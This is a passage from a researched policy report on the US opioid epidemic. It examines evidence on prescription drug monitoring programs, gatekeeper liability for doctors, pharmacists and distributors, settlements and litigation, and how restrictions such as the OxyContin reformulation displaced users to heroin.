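The results for proactive programs were more plausible. Cerdá and colleagues found that states with proactive programs had lower death rates from the oxycodone group than states with a weak program or none in all three periods they studied. The rates were 28% lower in 2002–2004, 7% lower in 2005–2009 and 11% lower in 2010–2016. However, deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone were 22% higher in the last period, and total opioid deaths were no lower.

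In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at mandates, using deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020. They found no clear change overall in deaths from the oxycodone group, with a rate 2% lower under a mandate, a difference that chance could easily explain. Under a mandate, the rate was 11% higher among Black people and 14% higher among Hispanic people. The rate of all opioid deaths was also 15% higher under a mandate.

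Illicit fentanyl was spreading in the same years and reached states at different times. If it arrived in some states around the time their mandates began, the mandates would look more harmful than they were. Santaella-Tenorio, Keyes and colleagues, in *The role of prescription opioid and cannabis supply policies*, also linked mandates to additional opioid deaths, but they used the same national death records for the same years, so their result is not independent confirmation.

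### Why the studies disagree

A systematic review by Puac-Polanco and colleagues covered 29 studies published between 2009 and 2019. Eleven of the 16 studies on prescribing found a reduction, as did all three on diversion and supply, but only four of the eight on deaths. PDMPs act on prescribing directly and on deaths only through a long series of later events, so it makes sense that the results on deaths are less consistent.

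Researchers also disagree about when a program begins. A state might start collecting records in 2004, let doctors search them online in 2009 and require them to do so in 2013. One researcher might compare the years before and after 2004, and another the years before and after 2013. Both would be studying "the PDMP", but the first would mostly be measuring the effect of a database that doctors could not use.

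Mandates cause the same difficulty. Buchmueller and Carey counted ten mandate states by the end of 2013, including those whose laws covered only pain clinics or patients who raised suspicion. Joshi and colleagues, who excluded laws limited to settings such as pain clinics, counted two in 2013 and 36 in 2020. A study that treats Louisiana's narrow early law like New York's broad one will probably understate the effect of broad mandates.

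States also often change several rules at once. Kentucky and Ohio passed pain clinic laws at about the same time as their mandates, and Kentucky also let doctors' assistants run the searches. Analysts can adjust for such changes, but estimating the effect of each rule is hard with only a few states to compare.

### Doctors who ignore the mandate

Doctors do not always check the PDMP when the law requires it. Colorado has required a check before a second opioid prescription since 2018, with some exceptions. Hoppe, Tolle and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Statewide Opioid Prescribing Limits and Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Mandates*, followed patients in one large health system in the law's first year. Doctors could open the PDMP from the patient's electronic record without a separate login, yet they checked it for only 13.1% of second prescriptions. The researchers could not identify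 every exception, so compliance was probably somewhat higher.

The same doctors kept 78.5% of first prescriptions within the law's seven-day limit. A limit on days is easy to follow, and short prescriptions were already becoming more common. The database did contain information the doctors lacked, since about 30% of the patients who appeared new to opioids in the health system's own records had received them elsewhere.

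To test what happens when clinicians start to comply with PDMP rules, Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, studied 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who were not following them. They randomly assigned the clinicians to receive no email, an email about the clinical benefits or an email about the legal requirement. Over the next 60 days, 11.8% of those who received no email took the step they had neglected, such as opening an account or running a search, compared with 25.9% of those who received the clinical email and 38.3% of those who received the legal one.

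The volume of opioids the clinicians prescribed did not change, and neither did a combined measure of risky prescribing. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons between states. But these clinicians prescribed few opioids to begin with, about 106 days' supply each over two months, or enough for fewer than two patients taking them every day. Many of those who responded had only opened an account. The trial is therefore a better test of reminders than of what would happen if a heavy prescriber checked every patient.

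Surgeons' prescribing also seems to have changed little. Constantin, Waljee and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*, compared 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 and 2018 with ten that had none. Across nearly 600,000 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or older, they found no overall change in opioid prescribing or in harm within 30 days. In the five states with the strictest mandates, the share of opioid prescriptions for more than seven days fell by 3.0 percentage points, but the other measures did not improve.

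These results are compatible with the fall in doctor shopping. A surgeon who looks up a 73-year-old after a knee replacement will usually find nothing alarming and prescribe what she had planned. The database doesn't show how many tablets a knee replacement requires. A mandate can therefore help with the small number of patients who hide other prescriptions but do little about routine overprescribing.

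### Risk scores

Some PDMPs now give doctors risk scores as well as a patient's prescription history. The dominant product, Bamboo Health's NarxCare software, calculates several three-digit scores for each patient, including one for overdose risk. *Dosing Discrimination*, a California Law Review article, lists inputs that include the number of prescribers, how the patient pays, how far the patient travels, and any history of criminal charges or sexual trauma. Bamboo keeps the formula secret, so a patient with a high score cannot find out exactly what raised it.

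These inputs have the same weakness as a pharmacist's red flags, since both can result from illness or poverty. A woman with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, could get a higher score because she drives a long way to a specialist and gets extra prescriptions from emergency doctors during attacks.

People who use many prescribers are more likely to have an opioid poisoning. In Buchmueller and Carey's data, half of the people who had a poisoning had at some point used five or more prescribers within six months, compared with 18% of those who never had one. But poisonings are rare, so most of the people flagged by a five-prescriber rule would never have one. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 had a poisoning, the rule would flag 50 of them and 1,782 others, which means more than 97% of the people flagged would never have been poisoned.

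A score that combines many inputs might do much better than this one rule. *Dosing Discrimination* objects that nobody outside the company had validated NarxCare, and argues that it probably overstates the risk for poor patients, women and racial minorities with complex pain. This is a reasonable inference from the inputs rather than a measured error rate, which is hard to obtain because the formula is secret. The article proposes that the FDA regulate the software as a medical device, which would require evidence that it is safe and works.

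Doctors may find a high score hard to ignore even if they distrust it. The DEA uses PDMP data to look for suspicious prescribers, so fear of an investigation can push doctors, like pharmacists, towards refusing a patient.

### Privacy and police access

New York was collecting prescription records by computer decades before it required doctors to search them. A 1972 law required a copy of each Schedule II prescription, with the patient's name and address, to be sent to the state health department. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that fear of exposure would keep people from medicine they needed.

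The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in Whalen v. Roe (1977). Justice Stevens acknowledged that large government databases threaten privacy, but found New York's safeguards adequate. The state locked up the records, destroyed them after five years and made it a crime to disclose them publicly. The Court did not decide whether a system with weaker protections would be constitutional. According to the opinion, the department received about 100,000 forms a month, which amounts to roughly two million over 20 months, and in that time officials used the data in only two investigations of patients.

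Far more people can search a modern PDMP. States with proactive programs usually let the police do so without a warrant, a subpoena or even an active investigation, according to Cerdá and colleagues. Other states are stricter. Oregon required a court order, and the DEA, which can issue its own subpoenas without first asking a judge, complained that this kept its investigators from records they were entitled to under federal law. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the DEA's subpoena power overrode Oregon's requirement. In 2022 the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, enforced a DEA subpoena for New Hampshire's records over a Fourth Amendment objection.

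The practical argument for giving investigators easy access is that they need evidence that a crime has probably occurred to get a warrant, and prescription records may be the best evidence. A doctor who gives every patient the same three drugs is obvious in a PDMP but may be almost impossible to detect from outside the clinic. The argument against easy access is that a search for one such doctor exposes the medical histories of all his patients, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

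Cerdá and colleagues tried to separate the features of proactive programs. Reports to prescribers and pharmacists were associated with fewer deaths from the oxycodone group of opioids. Reports to the police were not, although they were associated with fewer opioid deaths overall. Reports to licensing boards were associated with more deaths. These separate estimates are shaky because states tend to adopt the features together, but they support sending the records to doctors more than opening them to the police.

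## What gatekeepers earned and what failure cost them

Doctors, pharmacists and distributors often had information that could have kept pills from people who misused or resold them, but acting on it usually meant losing a sale. Legislators and courts can change this incentive by making gatekeepers pay when they ignore such information. The payment has to be likely and large enough to outweigh what they earn from the sales.

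### Kraakman's theory

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. He focused on private parties who can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, and called their responsibility gatekeeper liability. His main examples were lawyers and accountants, whose clients may need a professional's signature to carry out a fraud.

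Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman thought should hold before the law forces anyone into this role:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
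- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. He distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower reports possible misconduct to the authorities, while a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. American law makes drug distributors both whistleblowers and bouncers, because they must report suspicious orders and refuse to ship those they cannot clear. Pharmacists are mostly bouncers. A doctor who treats someone's back pain for years comes closest to a chaperone.

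### Where the conditions hold and where they fail

Direct penalties could not have stopped most diversion, because police cannot watch every patient who resells a bottle of oxycodone, let alone everyone who gives a few tablets to a relative. That was a good reason to enlist gatekeepers. The theory adds less when the gatekeeper runs the scheme, as doctors at a pill mill do, because prosecutors can charge them as drug traffickers.

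Gatekeepers also had little financial reason to act on their own. A bank looks for forged cheques because it may have to bear the loss, but a distributor lost nothing when a pharmacy's customers resold its tablets. Doctors are a partial exception, because many of them care about their patients' health. In Schnell's model, this concern makes doctors stricter when patients can resell their pills.

Prescribers and pharmacists fit the theory worst on reliable prevention, because there are so many of them. A patient whom one doctor refuses can try another. Distributors look much more promising, since AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson have 90% of the opioid market, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025). A pharmacy that all three refuse will struggle to buy in bulk, but it may still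 find a smaller supplier. Smaller wholesalers such as Masters and Southwood sold large amounts to very dubious customers.

Diversion is hard to detect for a doctor, who cannot measure pain, and for a pharmacist with a queue of customers. Distributors could detect it more easily because they already had the sales records. A data expert testified that the three companies also had access to dispensing data that would have let them identify doctors who prescribed far more than others. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of doctors who often prescribed drugs it considered troublesome.

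Distributors therefore come closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions. But he required gatekeepers who "can and will" prevent misconduct, and the big three had strong reasons not to.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose a company gains G by ignoring suspicious orders. If the government catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F, the company expects to lose p × F. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money if p × F is greater than G. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million penalty is an expected loss of $1 million, so it won't deter such a company if it expects to make $2 million by ignoring the orders.

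McKesson's $150 million settlement in 2017 looks small beside its sales. Fry described McKesson as a $192 billion wholesaler. At that rate it sold about $22 million of goods an hour, so the settlement equalled a little under seven hours of sales.

That comparison is misleading because revenue is not profit, and a wholesaler passes most of what it receives on to manufacturers. Most of the revenue also came from products other than opioids. Fortune estimated that drugs containing oxycodone and hydrocodone brought in about $2.9 billion in 2015, or 1.5% of McKesson's revenue. The penalty equaled about 19 days of those sales. Even those sales overstate what McKesson gained by breaking the rules, because the company could have sold most of the same pills while obeying them.

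The relevant gain is the profit on orders that a careful company would have refused. Nobody has published that number, but an invented example shows what it depends on. If McKesson's opioid sales had stayed at $2.9 billion a year for five years, with 5% of them from orders it should have refused and a profit of two cents on each dollar, those orders would have earned it $14.5 million.

The company might also have had more to lose by refusing. A pharmacy that cannot get its oxycodone may take its orders for insulin and antibiotics to another wholesaler too. If the affected pharmacies bought nine dollars of other products for every dollar of suspicious opioids, at the same profit margin, the gain from keeping them as customers would be $145 million.

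Delay reduces the penalty's effective cost to the company. The government's allegations covered 2008 to 2013, and McKesson paid roughly six years after the middle of that period. For a company that could earn 8% a year on its money, paying $150 million six years after a sale is equivalent to paying about $95 million at the time of the sale.

| What refusal would cost the company | Gain from looking away | Chance of penalty needed, paid at once | Chance needed, paid six years later |
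|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suspicious opioid orders | $14.5 million | about 10% | about 15% |
| The pharmacies' other orders as well | $145 million | about 97% | No chance is high enough |

The same $150 million could therefore be a strong deterrent or a useless one, depending on how many customers would leave. McKesson's real penalty was also larger than the payment, because it had to suspend some of its sales of controlled drugs and suffered bad publicity. But a company that barely investigates its customers also saves on compliance staff, which adds to G.

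McKesson admitted that it kept missing suspicious orders after its 2008 settlement, which suggests that the expected penalty was too low, at least at first. Distributors and large pharmacy chains across the industry paid just over $425 million in state and federal settlements between 2008 and mid-2017, by Fry's count.

The 2017 agreement raised F and set financial penalties in advance for breaking the new compliance terms. It also included an independent monitor, which the Justice Department describes as the first in a civil settlement of this kind. A monitor makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach, and because the penalties are already fixed, the company might pay within months.

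### The pull of volume

A company can drift towards selling more even if its managers are not corrupt. At American Pain, Cadet earned $75 for each patient she saw. The pharmacy chains allegedly gave pharmacists targets that left too little time for checks. In each case, refusing took effort and reduced income, while the harm from a bad sale fell on someone else.

The trial evidence in Keenan's opinion shows that an employee of the distributor AmerisourceBergen emailed certain pharmacies to warn them that they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones before "a bunch of orders" went to the DEA. The company also adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's "primary business", though an investigator might have seen that as a reason to lower the limit. Less than a year later, the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying opioids.

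AmerisourceBergen set a pharmacy's order threshold at three times its average monthly purchases over the past four months, so a steady customer could triple its order in a single month without exceeding the threshold. One Cabell County pharmacy still exceeded it 775 times between 2007 and 2011. The company reported 16 of those orders, or about 2%.

Staff may have had good reasons to clear many of the others. Cardinal's employees testified that they thoroughly investigated requests for higher limits, and the DEA had seen all three companies' programs without objecting to the designs. Some McKesson employees also said they followed established procedures, but others called the increases "almost automatic".

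Federal investigators thought McKesson's Colorado warehouse used increases as a sales tool. McKesson denied it and told Fry that it leaves commonly diverted medicines out of the sales figures that determine pay. If so, its sales staff earned nothing directly from an extra bottle of oxycodone. But if a pharmacy stopped buying from McKesson, they could still lose credit for everything else it bought, so the policy would have weakened the incentive to grant increases without removing it.

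Competition also makes refusal feel pointless. If one wholesaler turns a pharmacy away and a rival supplies it instead, the first wholesaler loses a customer and the town receives just as many pills. A manager who foresees this can sincerely believe that refusing would do no good, and if every manager reasons this way, nobody refuses. The later settlement addresses this problem by requiring distributors to tell a shared clearinghouse which pharmacies they have dropped.

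### One lenient doctor in a careful town

Suppose a town has ten doctors, and each has a 90% chance of refusing a man who wants pills to sell. If their decisions are independent and he visits all ten, he has a 65% chance of getting at least one prescription. If each doctor's chance of refusing him rises to 95%, he still has a 40% chance of getting one.

Now suppose nine doctors refuse him every time and the tenth always prescribes. The town's doctors are as strict on average as they were at the start, but he will always succeed, and so will anyone he tells about the tenth doctor. Making the other nine more careful would then accomplish nothing.

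Prescribing in Cabell County, West Virginia, was similarly concentrated. The top 1% of prescribers prescribed more than 40% of the opioid doses in a given year. The two largest were Deleno Webb, who prescribed over 14 million doses between 1997 and 2017, or more than 1,800 a day, and Philip Fisher, who prescribed more than 10 million by 2012. Both eventually lost their medical licences for excessive prescribing.

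Because a handful of doctors prescribed a large share of the county's pills, a pharmacy or wholesaler could have checked the prescriptions behind that share by looking closely at those doctors. The concentration does not by itself show misconduct, since a pain specialist will prescribe more opioids than a dermatologist.

### Industry influence on the rules

Gatekeepers also influenced how strictly they were supervised. In *The Political Economy of the Opioid Epidemic*, Cuéllar and Humphreys begin by noting that the United States had earlier opioid epidemics when almost no regulation existed, yet the worst one began with approved products that licensed companies and doctors supplied under extensive government control.

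They call their explanation diluted regulatory governance. Officials respond to the harm, but they act late, sometimes contradict themselves, and are milder than the damage would lead people to expect. Drug companies benefited from legal loopholes and lax state and federal enforcement. Their close relationships with doctors helped sales, and the law limited doctors' risk of prosecution by leaving room for wilful blindness.

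Some of the influence was cultural. Donations to universities, museums and civic groups improved companies' reputations. Many policymakers had come to regret the harsh treatment of crack cocaine users, and the industry and its allies could dismiss worries about rising prescriptions as a "drug war mentality". Cuéllar and Humphreys also think police responded more gently because many of the people addicted to prescription opioids were white and middle-class.

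Because opioid medicines help people, a company that opposes a restriction can usually point to real patients who would suffer from it, and sometimes the company will be right. Regulators then have to judge separately whether each objection is sincere and whether it is correct.

This account fits the long delays at the DEA, but it is hard to test because many things could have weakened enforcement. The best-known example is industry lobbying for the 2016 law on suspensions, but suspensions had already collapsed by then, partly for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

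### The national settlements

Lawsuits by states, cities and counties led to much larger bills. The three big distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion to resolve thousands of these cases, according to Carrier Management (2025). That is 140 times McKesson's 2017 penalty, although three companies share it. They also accepted the rules on monitoring and data sharing that led to the clearinghouse.

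Newsday reports that settlements across the industry could exceed $50 billion. Pharmacy chains are still adding to that total. Walgreens, CVS and Walmart agreed to pay the federal government, and Law360's *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals* describes proposed settlements that union health funds reached with those three chains and three drug companies. In August 2026 Albertsons and its subsidiary Safeway were on trial in Washington State, where the judge refused to dismiss the state's case midway through, according to Law360's *Albertsons Loses Bid For Midtrial Win In Wash. Opioid Case*.

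Many of the lawsuits relied on public nuisance, a legal claim traditionally used against people who unreasonably interfere with a right the whole public shares, for example by blocking a road or polluting a river. Local governments argued that flooding a town with opioids was similar. The companies replied that this reasoning would allow nuisance claims against anyone who sells a product that affects public health, and that the law on defective products fits such cases better.

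Courts have not agreed on an answer. Newsday found no decisive trend among the cases that went to trial. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court will decide whether Philadelphia can bring a public nuisance claim against CVS and other pharmacies (O'Brien, 2026, *Pa. SC will decide fate of Philadelphia's 'public nuisance' opioid lawsuit*).

### Huntington and Cabell County

Communities in West Virginia stayed out of the national distributor settlement because they hoped to recover more on their own. Huntington and surrounding Cabell County had sued the three distributors in 2017. The companies had shipped about 81 million pills to the county over eight years. Between 2001 and 2018, 1,002 people there died of opioid-related overdoses.

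Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of prescription drugs. He found that the companies had substantially complied with their duty to monitor and report suspicious orders, and that the actions of doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted the drugs came between the shipments and the harm. He also rejected the local governments' request that the companies fund a 15-year, $2.5 billion plan for prevention and treatment.

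The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, first asked West Virginia's highest court to settle the nuisance question, but that court declined because the parties still disputed the facts. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit threw out Faber's judgment. Writing for all three judges, Keenan held that excessive distribution of opioids can be a public nuisance in West Virginia and that Faber had misunderstood the distributors' duties. Faber had required them to guard only against pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market, a test that is not in the CSA or its regulations. Keenan also pointed out that Faber had barely addressed the documents showing how often the companies raised their limits.

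Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, quotes his finding that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" drove the volume of opioids. Faber asked how it could be unreasonable for a wholesaler to supply pills for prescriptions that doctors wrote in good faith. Beck (2026), in *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*, reports that Faber thought the plaintiffs had essentially treated the volume itself as unreasonable. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Jenkins that they will appeal.

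Faber's question is a strong challenge on causation. If most of the pills went to patients whose doctors sincerely thought they needed them, a distributor that reported every suspicious order might still have shipped most of the same pills. The question is weaker against the complaint that the companies raised limits to avoid reporting, because they had to report suspicious orders to the DEA whatever the doctors intended.

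Faber's finding that most doctors acted in good faith also leaves open the possibility that a large share of the pills came from doctors who did not. In a county where 1% of prescribers wrote over 40% of the doses, the other 99% could all have been honest. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the few heavy prescribers were writing illegitimate prescriptions, and he found no competent evidence of that.

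### Whether late liability deters

If the distributors split $21 billion equally, each would pay $7 billion. A one-in-twenty chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $350 million before discounting for delay, more than twice the larger gain in the McKesson example. Executives who in 2008 had expected such a bill would have had a strong reason to investigate their customers.

The companies probably did not expect the penalty. Courts still disagree about whether nuisance law covers these sales, so few people could have estimated the likelihood sensibly in 2008. A penalty that nobody expects cannot change what a company does, however large it is. The people who made the decisions may also have left by the time the penalty is due, and shareholders pay it.

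The settlements may better deter the next generation of managers, who now know that a distributor can owe billions for sales it made years earlier. But the Huntington case, which concerns shipments as far back as 2006, has lasted nine years without producing a payment. A manager might conclude from it that a determined company can postpone liability almost indefinitely. Settlements also help pay for the damage, which is a good reason to pursue them even if they deter no one.

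Inspections seem to have worked faster than financial penalties. McKesson's Colorado warehouse began reporting its backlog of suspicious orders soon after the DEA's 2013 visit, years before the company's second settlement. The visit may have made punishment suddenly seem likely.

### Why harsher penalties can hurt patients

A pharmacist earns a small profit on a prescription, but the patient gets the pain relief. Suppose she makes $10 by filling one and expects to lose $1,000 if it turns out to be illegitimate. She comes out ahead on average only if the chance of that is below 1%. Faced with 100 prescriptions that each have a 2% chance of being illegitimate, she would refuse them all, turning away about 98 genuine patients to stop about two bad sales. If the penalty doubled, she would also refuse prescriptions with a 0.5% to 1% chance of being illegitimate.

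Kraakman's concern about innocent third parties applies here. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability, or liability without fault, would make online gatekeepers too cautious. The CSA's knowledge requirement should protect careful pharmacists, but a nervous company may not trust investigators to recognise an honest mistake, and it can always protect itself by refusing more people.

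Holding gatekeepers liable only for what they know creates the opposite temptation, to avoid finding out. Zittrain describes two early lawsuits over defamatory posts online. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe partly because it believed, wrongly, that the company could not screen what its users uploaded. Four years later another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because the company screened posts. A company comparing the two rulings would have had a reason to stop screening.

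*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to defeat this "head-in-the-sand" strategy. Gatekeepers would have to act on weaker suspicion and report what they know to a single regulator, who could combine it with other evidence. Distributors already have a similar duty to report suspicious orders, but it works only if the regulator reads the reports.

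## What happened when access was tightened

When a pharmacist refuses to fill an opioid prescription, the number of sales falls by one, whoever the customer was. A student who wanted the pills for a party may forget about it, which is deterrence. A roofer who has taken oxycodone every day for three years may buy heroin instead, which is displacement to another source. A woman with severe arthritis may lose access to treatment and go home in pain. Sales figures can't show how many people fall into each group.

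The roofer will go into withdrawal soon after his last tablet, so he has an urgent reason to find more. The student won't go into withdrawal and may never look for a dealer. The same restriction can therefore push people who are already dependent towards more dangerous drugs and keep others from becoming dependent. The harm can appear within months, but the benefit may take years to show up in the death figures.

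### The new OxyContin tablet

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that turned gummy when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. The company stopped shipping the old tablets on August 5 and began shipping the new ones four days later, without public notice. Economists can use the change as a natural experiment because it disrupted one kind of misuse across the country at almost the same time, without affecting treatment for patients who swallowed their tablets whole.

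In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reasoned that the new tablet would have the largest effect in states where OxyContin misuse was common. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before the change, heroin death rates were about the same in high-misuse and low-misuse states. From 2011 they rose faster in the high-misuse states. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.8 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. On that estimate, Rhode Island's rate would have risen by about 2.5 more than Illinois's, a large difference given that the national rate in 2010 was 1.0.

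The result held when the economists left out Florida, where officials were closing pill mills, and when they adjusted for monitoring programs. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths, so a broader crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new tablet may account for as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because they extrapolated it from differences between states to the whole country.

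In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to find when the trend in heroin deaths changed. The most likely month was September 2010, immediately after the switch to the reformulated pill. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a downward turn in that quarter. Heroin deaths rose most in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market, as one would expect if people were moving from oxycodone to heroin.

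Both teams found that the new tablet saved no lives overall in the first few years. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the tablet prevented. The tablet did reduce OxyContin misuse, as Purdue had intended, with reported misuse falling by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so even a fairly small number of people switching to it could have cancelled the benefit. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third of whom had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% chose heroin, or about 23% of everyone surveyed. Only 3% said they had stopped using drugs.

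Alpert cautioned in the American Economic Association's *The heroin balloon* (2018) that the new tablet might still help in the long run if fewer people started misusing OxyContin. That benefit had not outweighed the harm by 2017. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarises a follow-up by Powell and Pacula, who found that states with the most misuse before the new tablet also had larger rises in deaths involving cocaine and, from about 2013, fentanyl. They inferred that the new tablet had helped illegal drug markets expand in those states and that total overdose deaths were higher as a result.

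#### A challenge from West Virginia

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, doubt that OxyContin deserves so much of the blame. Most of the opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia between 2006 and 2014 were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone. Shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011. The shift from prescription to illicit opioids in the state's overdose deaths matched the timing of that peak better than the release of the new OxyContin tablet a year earlier.

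Lundstrom and colleagues' result depends on how they counted shipments. When they weighted shipments by strength, the peak moved to late 2012 and fitted the deaths worse than the introduction of the new tablet did. They also studied only one state and had no comparison group, so the studies across states are stronger evidence. But if they are right, a general shortage of pills, rather than one product change, displaced people. That would still be displacement, but more of the restrictions would have contributed to it.

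Heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research that found some people were switching from prescription opioids to heroin before 2010. The new tablet probably sped up this shift.

### Monitoring mandates and heroin

The evidence on must-access mandates is more mixed. In a 2016 paper in Health Affairs, Dowell and colleagues studied state policies from 2006 to 2013 and found no rise in heroin deaths where states combined a mandate with a pain-clinic law. They estimated a fall, but too imprecisely to rule out chance.

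*Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (KC, Kim and Liu, 2022) found that after states introduced prescription monitoring mandates, opioid prescriptions fell by 6.1% and heroin deaths rose by 50.1%. The rise was 6.37 deaths per million people a year, or about 64 a year in a state of ten million.

In EmoryBusiness' *Mandated Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions Have Unintended and Deadly Consequences* (2024), KC said the team had expected some switching, but not as much as it found. He thought the mandates had also protected people who would otherwise have become addicted. That is plausible, but a count of heroin deaths can't confirm it.

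Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, traced more of the steps between a restriction and a death. They studied electronic monitoring programs, with or without a mandate, introduced between 1993 and 2018. In private insurance claims, the number of people receiving opioids fell by 13%. Doctors stopped prescribing to some patients but did not reduce the dose or length of the prescriptions they still wrote.

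Opioid prescriptions fell most in percentage terms for new patients, by 23% compared with 12% for long-term users, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022). But long-term users accounted for most of the reduction because they receive most opioid prescriptions. They were also the most likely to be dependent. Some obtained prescriptions in other states. Balestra and colleagues estimate that for every six people who lost their legal supply, one person started using heroin. This ratio is rough because they inferred it from separate datasets and did not follow individuals.

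| Outcome after a state introduced an electronic program | Prescription opioids | Illicit opioids | All opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7% fewer | 8% more (heroin) | No change |
| Overdose deaths | 7% fewer | About 14% more (heroin and fentanyl) | No change |

Prescription-opioid deaths fell under these programs, but heroin deaths rose. Judging by total deaths, the programs seem to have changed which drug people died from rather than how many people died. They also raised hospital costs for opioid poisonings by 3%.

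### Why the mandate studies conflict

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues, who linked mandates to more opioid deaths between 2013 and 2020, point out that earlier studies covered years when prescription opioids caused most of the deaths. Dowell's data ended in 2013, just as illicit fentanyl was beginning to spread. Moving from oxycodone to street drugs was much riskier in 2018 than in 2008, so the same law could have had different effects in those two years.

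The places studied also differed. KC and colleagues found no statistically significant switching to heroin in states with less dependence on painkillers, less heroin or better access to addiction treatment. That pattern makes sense, although the result does not prove that nobody in those states switched. A study that includes many such states will find less switching.

The researchers also studied different policies. Dowell's group studied mandates combined with pain-clinic laws, KC's group studied mandates, and Balestra's group studied electronic databases in general. If closing pill mills prevents deaths and checking every patient does not, the combination could reduce deaths even if mandates alone do harm.

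### Closing pill mills

Florida is the best-known case of a crackdown followed by fewer deaths. Drug overdose deaths there rose by 61% between 2003 and 2009, then fell from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012, according to the CDC. These totals include heroin deaths, so any increase in heroin deaths in Florida over those two years was too small to offset the fall in other overdose deaths.

The new OxyContin arrived during the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. Webster and his co-authors therefore compared Florida with North Carolina, which also received the new tablets but had no similar crackdown. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, they estimated that Florida had 1.5 fewer opioid deaths per 100,000 people in 2011 than it would have had without the crackdown, or about 285 fewer deaths.

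Florida's figures could still omit some displacement, because so many of the pill mills' customers lived in other states. If a man from Kentucky could no longer buy pills in Broward County and later died of a heroin overdose at home, his death would appear in Kentucky's figures rather than Florida's.

*Regulating Quasi-Legal Markets* (Mizushima, Powell and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of the 11 states that passed laws to control pill mills, found less doctor shopping, less problematic prescribing and fewer overdose deaths. Shipments of opioids to practitioners, who could sell them directly to patients, fell by 74%, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Deaths fell by more than the drop in prescribing would suggest, and the study found no substantial move to illegal drugs.

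That is encouraging, because these laws target the businesses most likely to supply drugs for misuse and leave most doctors alone. The analysis by Joshi and colleagues points the same way. Mandates were associated with an 11% higher death rate from all drugs, while pain-clinic laws with criminal penalties were associated with a 15% lower one. The 15% figure deserves less weight, because they included the clinic laws only to adjust for them. Other researchers found that clinic laws with criminal penalties were associated with fewer deaths from some opioids but more than double the rate of heroin deaths. The evidence that closing pill mills causes little displacement is therefore promising but unsettled.

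### Teenagers who never started

If tightening access prevents people from becoming dependent, the benefit should be easiest to see among young people. *State-level prescription drug monitoring program mandates and adolescent injection drug use* (Earlywine, Hadland and Raifman) used school surveys of 331,025 students aged 17 and 18 from 1995 to 2017 to compare changes in injection drug use in 18 states that introduced mandates with changes in 29 that had not. Just before the mandates, 3.5% of students said they had ever injected an illegal drug. The mandates were associated with a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 43%, and the difference lasted at least four years.

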